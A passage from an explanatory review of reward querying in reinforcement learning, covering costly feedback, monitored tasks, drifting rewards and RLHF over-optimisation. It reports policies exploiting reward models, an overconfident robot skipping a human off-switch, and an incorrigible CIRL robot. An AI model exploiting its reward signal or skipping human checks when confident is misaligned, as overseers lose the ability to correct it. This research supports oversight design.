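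Fixed-N's regret was about the same regardless of the gap between the arms. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and clearly better when the gap was small. The mind-changing heuristic committed earlier than either and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. Wrong commitments added little regret when the gap was small or the run was short, and the heuristic sometimes had the lowest regret in those cases. In long runs with large gaps, they added a lot, and Delta Max Regret did better.

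One of their variants used UCB to choose the arms and queried every round until it was confident that one arm was better. This rule can fail to stop the querying, and it did about as badly as querying for the whole run. UCB soon rarely tries the worse arm, so the learner stays unsure about it and keeps requesting grades for the better one. Querying whichever of the two leading candidates had fewer grades fixed the problem when the gap between the arms was large. For small gaps, the agent also needed a rule for deciding when the difference was not worth measuring.

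Tucker and colleagues also used records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown visitors articles at random. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of 20 articles using numerical features of the article and the visitor, and could see the reward for a deduction of 0.01 or 0.1. Delta Max Regret earned as much reward per round, after deductions, as a model fitted to all the data without any deductions. Fixed-N improved over time but did poorly because it checked the reward more often than it needed to. Neither algorithm did worse when it started with a guess at the number of rounds and doubled that guess as needed.

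In all these tests, a person wrote the formula for when to stop. The results are therefore good evidence for rules that a training program could apply, but weaker evidence about what a policy learns when asking is one of its own actions.

### When observation is part of the task

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues study that case in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with several steps. It lists the situations, the available actions, where each action leads and what reward it gives. The paper adds a second process, the monitor, with its own situations, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the task reward but never changes that reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the task rewards, seen or unseen, and the monitor's rewards, which may be negative.

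In a simple case, the monitor has one action, "ask", which gives the agent a grade and a reward of −c. The monitor can also be a camera that works only in some rooms, or a supervisor who is present only some of the time. The agent may then have to plan several moves ahead to see a reward at all.

The experiments compared five versions of Q-learning that differed only in how they handled a missing reward. Each was tested on three small grids. In the Simple grid, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.2 each time it chooses to see its reward, which it can do at any step. The Penalty grid adds squares that subtract 10. In the Button grid, the agent switches monitoring on or off by pressing a button, and loses 0.2 for every step while it is on. The best policy in every grid goes to the goal and avoids any penalty squares and unnecessary monitoring.

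| Treatment of unseen rewards | What the agent learned | Grids solved |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | To ask where rewards were positive and to cross penalty squares without asking | None |
| Skip the update | To ask at every step | None |
| Separate Q-values for task and monitor, added together | To walk into a wall in one corner of the Button grid | Simple, Penalty |
| Separate Q-values, with the task first | To leave monitoring on in the Button grid | Simple, Penalty |
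| Fill them in with a reward model | The best policy | All three |

In the first row, asking at the goal gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while not asking counts as 0. On a penalty square, asking gives −10.2 and not asking still counts as 0, so the learner treats an unseen penalty as no penalty. In the second row, the learner updates its Q-values only when it sees a reward, so it never learns how well it could do without asking.

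The reward model in the last row is a table of the average reward seen so far for each action in each situation. Parisi and colleagues prove that this version reaches the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action without limit and three other conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any combination of task and monitor situations to any other, every task reward must be visible under some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or nothing. When rewards were noisy, the learner took up to twice as long as one that always saw its reward.

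Even with a reward model, the Q-value of asking is 0.2 lower than that of not asking, so the learner still has no reason to ask, and its early queries come from forced exploration. With two monitoring options, about half of its random moves include a request, so queries become rarer as random moves do. The programmer therefore largely sets the timing of what looks like a front-loaded schedule by choosing how fast the randomness fades. An optimal agent would ask less if c rose and might ask more if the run were longer, but either change would have little effect on this learner's early queries.

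Random exploration also works poorly in larger tasks. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes another vicious circle. The agent needs to explore to make its reward model accurate, but its Q-values guide the exploration and depend on that reward model. The paper's method breaks the circle by guiding exploration with counts instead of Q-values. The agent counts how often it has tried each combination of situation and action, including requests for rewards. If the least-tried combination has fallen too far behind, the agent goes straight to it, using separate estimates of how to get there.

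The required number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of steps taken. It only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so forced queries become ever rarer but do not stop. The method was tested in 100 runs on each of several tasks, with monitors that included a request button, experts who were not always available and a device the agent had to "level up". It was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs on every task. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random was enough to make optimistic learners fail. The successful agent sometimes queried too much, accepting penalties to observe rewards after it had found the best policy.

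Kazemipour and colleagues separate learning about rewards from earning them even more clearly. In "observe" episodes, their agent looks for rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it tries to earn as much as possible and assumes the worst about rewards it still hasn't seen. This caution matters when some rewards can never be seen, because an optimistic agent would keep looking for them forever. The caution can also make the agent miss a good option whose reward it can never see.

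Their mathematical guarantee is for a front-loaded schedule, with all the observe episodes at the start. In the experiments, however, they spread the observe episodes out so that their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, at a rate they tuned by hand for each task. Their method outperformed directed exploration on 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other five. In one task it learned to avoid squares with permanently hidden penalties, even though the monitor, when switched on, showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when it was given the workings of the monitor in advance.

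Both methods ensure that the agent queries its reward, but neither uses c to set how much the agent explores for rewards, so the designer still has to decide how many queries are worth making.

### Neural networks and hidden causes

The grids are small enough for an agent to keep its estimates in a table. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the tables with neural networks in a simulated room where a robot waters plants, which has more than 10¹⁸ possible situations. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, watering a wet one gives −1, and seeing the reward subtracts 0.2.

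The robot with a reward model quickly stopped asking and learned to water well. The two simpler treatments failed again, but their query patterns were the reverse of those in the small grids. The robot that counted unseen rewards as 0 asked all the time, and the one that skipped updates when the reward was unseen asked only when watering. A designer therefore cannot predict from the treatment of missing rewards alone which bad query habit a network will learn.

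In another test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered plants almost as well in the right half, because the reward model generalized from the plants on the left. When the right half contained cacti, the robot watered them too, although they looked different from the other plants and each watering gave a reward of −1. The robot never saw those rewards, so they couldn't correct its behavior.

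To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and optimised the policy for the worst of ten sampled models. The robot then watered one type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before, and familiar plants somewhat more often. This reduced the harm from a wrong guess, but the robot still could not ask about the unfamiliar plants.

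*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows that the kind of query can matter as much as the number of queries. The learner has a free but unreliable signal and can buy two kinds of evidence. An audit reveals a hidden fact during an episode, while a verification reveals the outcome afterwards. In the main tests, the outcome depends on a combination of several hidden facts, and early clues hint at each fact.

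Suppose there are three facts, each with a clue that has a correlation of 0.6 with it. A verified outcome has a correlation of 0.6³ = 0.216 with the combination of all three clues, and none with any single clue or pair. A learner that sees only outcomes gets no sign of progress until it has found the whole combination. An audit has a correlation of 0.6 with its own clue, so a learner that sees audits can work out the clues one at a time.

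In four simulated corridor tasks, learners trained on both audits and verified outcomes ended with regret between 0.00 and 0.07. Learners trained on verified outcomes alone ended with regret between 0.25 and 0.32, no better than if they had ignored the clues. This was true even of learners that verified every episode and spent five to six times as much on evidence. But Wang proves that audits cannot fully replace verification, because a learner that never verifies an outcome cannot guarantee a good policy where the same facts could lead to opposite outcomes.

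Wang also fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic, using a reward model that the language model could exploit. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when training relied on the reward model alone. With 5% of the responses verified and the results used to correct the reward model's errors, accuracy reached 0.98, matching full verification.

### What to test before relying on a learned rule

A designer can first test the agent on a case with a known answer, such as the choice between the safe and the uncertain reply. The agent should ask at once in a 100-round run and never in an 11-round one. The designer should also vary c and switch off random exploration. If the number of queries barely changes with c, or drops to zero without random exploration, the exploration settings are producing the queries and the agent has not learned when to ask.

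The designer should then compare the rule with simpler ones that make the same number of queries, such as asking early and stopping, or picking cases at random. *Which Rewards Matter?* found random picking surprisingly effective in some tasks, where labels were useful in situations that the recorded data rarely covered. The designer should tune every rule on problems that are not in the test, and the test should include runs as long as the real one. A test that stopped at 30 episodes would not have shown First-N overtaking BAMCP++.

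An agent can commit early to the wrong action and still have a good average return, so the designer should count those mistakes separately. The tests should include gaps near the hardest one, (c/T)^(1/3), which is about 0.05 when c = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds.

Finally, the designer needs true rewards for some cases where the agent did not ask for them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling had written the reward themselves, so they could see that the robot was wrong to water cacti. The robot's record contained only rewards from the left half of the room, where there were no cacti.

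## What happens when the reward changes after the agent has stopped asking

An agent that has stopped querying cannot detect that its reward has changed. For example, a model that follows Fixed-N over 10,000 rounds with K = 1 and c = 1 queries for the first 292 rounds and then settles on the better of two replies. If new drug guidance at round 3,000 makes that reply 0.3 worse than the alternative, the model keeps giving it for the remaining 7,000 rounds and loses 7,000 × 0.3 = 2,100 in reward. With fixed rewards, the bound on its regret for the whole run, including query costs, was 876.

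The model's records show no sign of the loss. Its last grade dates from round 292, so its estimates and its confidence in them are the same at round 9,000 as at round 293. It will not start querying again, as Tucker and colleagues' stopping argument implies. This does little harm when rewards are fixed, because the reasons for stopping remain valid, but when rewards change, those reasons can lapse without the agent detecting it. Only something outside its grades can restart the queries, such as a complaint from the wards or a rule tied to the round number.

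### An agent that expects its reward to change

The fault could lie in letting the agent choose its queries or in its belief that rewards are fixed. A variant of the earlier example with a safe and an uncertain reply can show which is responsible. The safe reply still earns 0.6, and a query still carries a penalty of 2. The agent has just asked about the uncertain reply and learned that it earns 1. Before each later round, there is a 1% chance that this reply breaks and earns 0 from then on, perhaps because a manufacturer changes the strength of a tablet. The agent knows all these rules.

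A myopic agent considers only whether the reply has already broken and ignores breakages still to come. In round s after the last grade, the chance that the reply has broken is 1 − 0.99^s. If it has, a query lets the model switch to the safe reply and earn 0.6 in every later round. With n rounds left, including the current one, the agent asks when

(1 − 0.99^s) × 0.6 × (n − 1) > 2

With 100 rounds left, the left side is 1.76 in the third round after a grade and 2.34 in the fourth, so the agent asks again after about four rounds. With ten rounds left, a query is justified only if the chance of breakage exceeds 37%, which takes more than 45 rounds without a grade. An agent with a recent grade therefore never asks again so late.

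With fixed rewards, the value of information can only fall while the agent does not query. When rewards can change, the agent's information goes out of date, which for a while raises the value of a new grade faster than the shrinking horizon lowers it.

The myopic agent asks too often because it assumes each good grade will hold for the rest of the run. Working backwards from the last round gives a better schedule of about one query every 25 rounds. The table compares four agents over the 100 rounds after the first grade, with query costs subtracted.

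| Agent | Queries if the reply never breaks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Believes rewards are fixed | 0 | 62.8 |
| Knows the 1% chance, myopic | 11 | 64.7 |
| Knows the 1% chance, cannot ask, switches to the safe reply after 50 rounds | 0 | 69.1 |
| Knows the 1% chance, plans its queries | 3 | 75.2 |

The agent in the last row chooses all its queries and does best, so agent choice alone does not cause the failure. An agent that correctly expects change spreads its queries over the run. If the reply never breaks, the agent in the last row queries near rounds 25, 49 and 73, then stops because the remaining 27 or so rounds are too few to justify another query.

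But its success depends on that 1% figure. If the agent believes the chance of breakage is 0.01% per round, it thinks the reply has at most about a 1% chance of breaking during the whole run. A query could then gain at most about 0.6, so the agent never asks. It expects to earn almost 100 but earns 62.8 on average, the same as an agent that believes rewards are fixed. It can't correct the figure because it would learn of a breakage only by asking. An agent can also be wrong about the kind of change. If it expects only the uncertain reply to break, it won't check whether the safe reply has improved.

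### Changes in actions the agent has given up

Seeing every reward it earns doesn't fully protect an agent, because the change may affect an action it no longer takes. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied ordinary bandits, where observing a reward is free. They divide the run into equal periods, pick one at random, and make a poor arm the best one during that period only. A learner that seldom tries the arm will probably try it too few times in that period to notice. Under mild conditions on how often the learner tries the poor arm, they prove that

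regret with the change ≥ C × T / (regret without the change)

where C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. A learner that performs very well when nothing changes must therefore do badly in some cases when something does. The regret of UCB grows only as log T with fixed rewards, so with changes it can reach order T/log T. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds that is a regret of about 9 without the change and about 1,100 with it. A learner can reduce the larger figure by trying inferior arms more often, but it cannot get both below order √T, or 100 in this case. A front-loaded schedule is more exposed still, since after the last query the agent observes no arm at all.

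Garivier and Moulines also ran a simulation with three arms over 10,000 rounds. Two arms had constant success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a rate of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 0.9. UCB found the improvement quickly because it had tried the third arm so rarely that its estimate was still uncertain. When the rate fell back to 0.4, UCB took a very long time to return to the first arm, although it received low rewards in every round. UCB averages all past rewards, so after 2,000 plays averaging 0.9 and another 2,000 averaging 0.4, its estimate is still 0.65.

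Two modified versions of UCB adapted much faster. One gives older rewards less weight, and the other averages only the rewards in a sliding window of recent rounds. Both come within a logarithmic factor of the √T limit if the designer knows roughly how many changes to expect and the gaps between arms don't shrink as runs get longer. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that, in the worst case over all gaps, the sliding-window version's regret grows faster than the best rate any policy can reach, whatever the window length and even when rewards change only once. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, add a change detector to an ordinary bandit algorithm and force it to keep trying actions that an effective algorithm would soon neglect, because it may otherwise miss changes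 there.

### Why a drifting reward needs more queries

Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine changing rewards with a limit on queries. Their learner chooses among K arms for T rounds and may see at most B rewards. They measure change by V, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean reward. For example, V is 0.3 if one arm's mean drops by 0.3 once, or if it drops by 0.0001 in each of 3,000 rounds.

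The best achievable regret per round is of order (K/B)^(1/2) with fixed rewards, ignoring logarithms, and (KV/B)^(1/3) with drift. To halve it, the overseer needs four times as many queries with fixed rewards and eight times as many with drift. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many and 1,000 times as many, respectively.

A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Let the learner split the run into m equal blocks and start afresh in each one, so that it never relies on old grades. Each block gets B/m queries, which leaves an error of about √(Km/B) in the learner's estimates. Meanwhile, rewards move by about V/m within a block. More blocks reduce the drift within each one but leave fewer queries to measure it. The two errors are equal when

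m = V^(2/3) × (B/K)^(1/3)

and each is then (KV/B)^(1/3). With two arms, V = 1 and 2,000 queries, the learner should use ten blocks of 200 queries, for an error of about 0.1. To get to 0.05, it needs 20 blocks of 800 queries, or 16,000 in all.

Li and Li prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case, so even one that picks its query times as it goes can't recover the square-root rate. Their proof uses a problem in which the best arm changes from one block to the next. A learner can't tell from grades in an early block which arm is best in a later one, so if it uses most of its budget early, it has too little left to find the later block's best arm.

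It is less certain whether an algorithm can reach the rate without knowing V in advance. Li and Li propose one, HYQUE, but it extends an earlier method, MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that a recently discovered error invalidates MASTER's published proof. The lower bound does not depend on MASTER. Li and Li also describe a simpler algorithm for when V is known.

If rewards drift at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, so B must too to keep the error constant. An agent that queries a shrinking share of rounds will eventually lose track of the rewards, however well it measured them at the start.

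### Confident learners and changed inputs

The agent sees every question whether or not it asks for a grade, so it can notice a change in the inputs even when it could miss a change in the rewards. When the children's ward starts using the hospital's model, the agent can tell from the questions that something is new. Whether this leads to more grading depends on the query rule.

A common acquisition rule requests labels where the learner is least certain. For a classifier, these cases lie near the decision boundary, where the prediction flips from one category to another. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a rule may miss changes further from the boundary, so the classifier fails to adapt. For example, a reward model may be 97% sure that the standard answer about a common antibiotic is correct, so the rule never sends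 that answer to the pharmacist. If the recommended dose changes, the reward model remains 97% sure and the rule still doesn't send the answer.

Zliobaite and colleagues developed strategies that combine uncertainty with randomisation and spread labelling over time. In their experiments, the strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere in the range of inputs. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a learner that adds randomness by multiplying its uncertainty threshold by a random number for each case, so it sometimes requests a label even when it is confident.

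Choosing which cases to label by uncertainty also makes changes harder to recognise. Suppose the pharmacist finds errors in 10% of the answers she reads in May and 20% in June. The model may have got worse, or the rule may have started to send her harder questions. The 2016 paper describes a remedy called the Split Strategy, which randomly divides incoming cases into two streams. It selects cases for labelling by uncertainty in one stream and at random in the other. The classifier trains on both sets of labels, but the change detector uses only the random set.

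Some learners save labels by increasing their labelling rate only after they detect a change. In one method in the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), the rate rises when the detector finds a change, later drops below its usual level to offset the extra labels, and finally returns to normal. However, the detector learns from labelled cases, so it cannot detect a change among cases that nobody labels. Detection therefore depends on the labels collected at the usual rate, since the extra ones arrive only afterwards, to help the classifier relearn.

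These studies are about classifiers, whose labels are categories rather than grades. A reward model is also a trained predictor, so the same blind spot should affect any rule that requests grades only where the reward model is unsure.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The overseer still has good reason to let the agent make some of the decisions about when to check the reward. The agent sees every situation, while the overseer sees only a few, so the agent may be the first to notice a change. In his 2016 post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano wanted the agent to detect changes of context on its own. Later work proves that an agent can do something similar under strong assumptions.

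*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and is shown an action rather than a grade. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. Small risks compound, so a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance of safety overall. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor.

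Their first, negative result is that an agent whose query rate falls towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. To show this, they divide the inputs into many small sections, such that knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent never asks about most sections and has to guess there.

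The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The second is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If the agent uses the mentor's action for an earlier input x′ on the current input x, the chance of safety changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's own as runs get longer, while its query rate approaches zero.

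The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have and usually follows one of the heavily weighted ones. It asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. It also asks at random, with probability T^(−1/(4n+2)) in each round for n features and T rounds, and uses those answers to adjust the weights. For a long run over a bounded range of inputs, these random queries make up most of the queries counted in the guarantee. So even this argument for an agent that recognises unfamiliar inputs relies on random checks at a constant rate within each run.

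*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which actions affect later situations and some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its query rate falls to zero. They also reduce the rate of random queries to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of input features. The rates in both papers fall very slowly when inputs have many features. Over a million rounds with one feature, the rate is 10% in the earlier paper and about 3% in the later one. With ten features, it is 72% and 53%. A language model's inputs need far more than ten features, so the guarantees show that such an agent is possible but do not give a practical query budget.

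The proofs also assume a fixed mentor, so their guarantees do not cover a pharmacist who changes her answers. The agent asks when an input is far from those it has seen, as when a ward with different patients starts using the model. But when new guidance reverses the answer to an old question, the input is still familiar and does not prompt the agent to ask. Its random queries may still reveal the new answer.

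*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does allow such changes. Its agent imitates a demonstrator and keeps a list of models of how the demonstrator might behave, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence. The agent uses a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives a full answer probability 0.7 and a brief one 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the agent answers fully with probability 0.5, answers briefly with probability 0.3, and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

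A model may depend on the whole history, so it can include a change of mind. For example, the pharmacist might always recommend 10 mg in one model but switch to 5 mg in June in another. The two models make the same predictions until June, so no earlier evidence can favour either. If the imitator still considers both plausible in June, the lowest probability they give each dose is 0, and the imitator is certain to ask.

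This protection works the same way as the 1% figure in the breakage example. The true demonstrator must appear in the list, and α must be small enough that the imitator keeps considering the right model. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's initial weight, which the designer has to estimate. A smaller α covers less likely changes but makes the imitator query more often about changes that never happen.

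In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators, the imitator had to recommend restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the requests. Because the clients' tastes never changed, the experiment provides little evidence of how the imitator would handle a change in practice.

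### When a confident agent stops deferring

A similar problem arises in the debate about whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that can act at once or first let a person decide whether to stop it. If the person judges correctly and the robot is unsure whether its action is good, the robot expects to do better by deferring, because the person will block the action only if it is harmful. If the robot is certain the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring.

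Suppose a robot gains 1 if its action is sound and loses 5 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Deferring to a person who prevents the loss is worth 0.9. If deferring reduces the reward by 0.01, it is still worth 0.89, so the robot should defer. But a robot that believes the chance of harm is only 0.1% underestimates both the risk of acting and the value of the check. It expects to gain just 0.005 from deferring, which is less than the 0.01 it would give up, so it acts and loses 0.49 on average compared with deferring.

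When rewards are fixed, an agent on the front-loaded schedule should stop asking once it is confident and right, because further checks would only waste the expert's time. But the agent cannot use its own confidence to establish that it is right.

Designers could instead keep the agent uncertain, for example by having it assume that the reward may change. That works only if the agent assigns enough probability to the relevant changes, unlike the agent in the breakage example, which put the chance at 0.01%. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes a related objection to the off-switch argument. It constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that would still obey as long as one small, verified component worked correctly, even if the rest of the model was wrong.

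A program that sends a random 2% of answers to the pharmacist could serve as such a component for reward queries. It doesn't need an estimate of how often guidance changes, and it selects answers at the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. Most of the pharmacist's grades will match the model's predictions, but the hospital still has to pay for them.

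## When training carries the agent beyond the cases that were checked

Training changes a model's answers, so old grades can become a poor guide even if the questions, the drug guidance and the pharmacist's standards stay the same. Suppose the hospital's model starts out writing two-sentence answers, and the pharmacist grades 500 of them. By the end of training the model writes full pages with dosing tables, and nobody has graded a page like that. A reward model fitted to the first 500 grades still gives every page a score, but that score is a guess at the grade the pharmacist would give.

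The front-loaded schedule suits a fixed list of actions, but a language model starts producing many new kinds of answer during training. Each new kind of answer, like each new type of question, needs queries soon after it first appears, which may be late in the run.

### How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

In each training cycle, the policy writes several answers to a question, and the ones the reward model scores highest become more likely. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way.

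Suppose true grades average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model's errors on familiar answers also have a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the variance in its scores is then error, so a familiar answer that scores 0.9 has an expected true grade of only 0.75. Suppose also that half the answers are of an unfamiliar kind, equally good on average, on which the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. About 17% of the unfamiliar answers score above 0.9, compared with 1.7% of the familiar ones. About ten in eleven answers scoring above 0.9 are therefore unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar answer that scores 0.9 has an expected true grade of 0.63. Training makes such answers more common, and if nobody grades them, nothing corrects the reward model before the next cycle.

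With independent errors like these, the true reward rises more slowly than the predicted one but does not fall. The true reward can fall when the reward model has learned a pattern that holds only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better among the labelled cases, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and training pushes the policy past the length at which longer answers stop being better. They had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

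### What happened when all the queries came first

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without showing them the true reward. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

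Three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, a program sent pairs of clips to a person, and a reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

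With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on only some of them. In Qbert, they never got past the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds.

The labelling rate declined over the run. Christiano and colleagues first collected comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour, which made up a quarter of the total in the robotics tasks and 500 of the 5,500 in the games. After T frames of training, the rate was proportional to a/(T + a), where a was 2 million frames for the robots and 5 million for the games. In a game, the rate therefore falls to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. About a quarter of the labels collected over those 45 million frames come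 from the second half. They wanted a reward model that was good from the start and could still adapt as the agent reached new situations. In the games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight. The queries never stop under this schedule, but their rate approaches zero, so there is no query floor.

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated labels and averaging five runs for each robotics task and three for each game. The variant that made all its queries at the start of training performed poorly. The agent went on to reach situations that the early clips had not shown, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced volleys that repeated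 endlessly. An untrained player loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained few examples of scoring. Christiano and colleagues conclude that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

However, the variant's queries both came early and showed only the behaviour of an untrained policy, so the result does not rule out that early labels on more varied behaviour would have been enough. In the games, the variant also had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, but that small difference is unlikely to explain the endless volleys.

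Another variant picked its queries at random. The standard method trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed from the agent's latest behaviour and sent the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than random selection, so the ablations support querying throughout training more strongly than they support choosing queries by model disagreement. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty crude and would have preferred to rank queries by their expected value of information, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed.

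The other variants used a single reward model with random queries, removed one safeguard against overfitting, replaced the clips with single moments, or fitted the reward model to true scores instead of comparisons. Using single moments would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. Comparisons worked much better than scores for the robots, but neither was consistently better in the games.

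Real labellers did not keep to the planned rate. On most games, agents trained on human labels did slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may be one reason, since it can concentrate labels on a narrow range of situations. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor strayed from the schedule. The hospital would have the same problem if the pharmacist graded a month's answers in one afternoon.

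### Over-optimisation in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual three stages: train the language model on good example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons of the language model's answers, and optimise the language model against the reward model. If developers go through the stages once, the schedule is front-loaded, and every label concerns an answer the language model gave before the last stage.

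Over-optimisation happens when further training against a reward model raises the predicted reward but lowers the true reward. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to generate 100,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons, and optimised language models against the smaller models.

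They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true reward, relative to the starting policy, follows

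best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from optimising, and the second is a loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers outside the range of the labelled ones. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

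More labels reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one. Penalising KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

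Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a single batch of labels can take a policy. In their model, M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence allow a gain in true reward of order

√min(log M, K)

The logarithm comes from picking the best of many draws. The highest of m draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so each further step up requires many times more draws. K should grow with log M to keep the two limits in balance, so an overseer with ten times as many labels should let the policy move only about 2.3 units further.

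Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they trained smaller reward models and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. With their smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Over the tested range, M rises 500-fold but √log M rises by only 40%. All the labelled answers came from the original model, so the experiment measures the benefit of a larger front-loaded batch. They leave to future work the case where labels are collected in response to earlier results.

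### Collecting labels on the changed policy

An overseer can instead stop partway, label answers from the partly trained policy, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so together they give

d(α − β log d + β log k)

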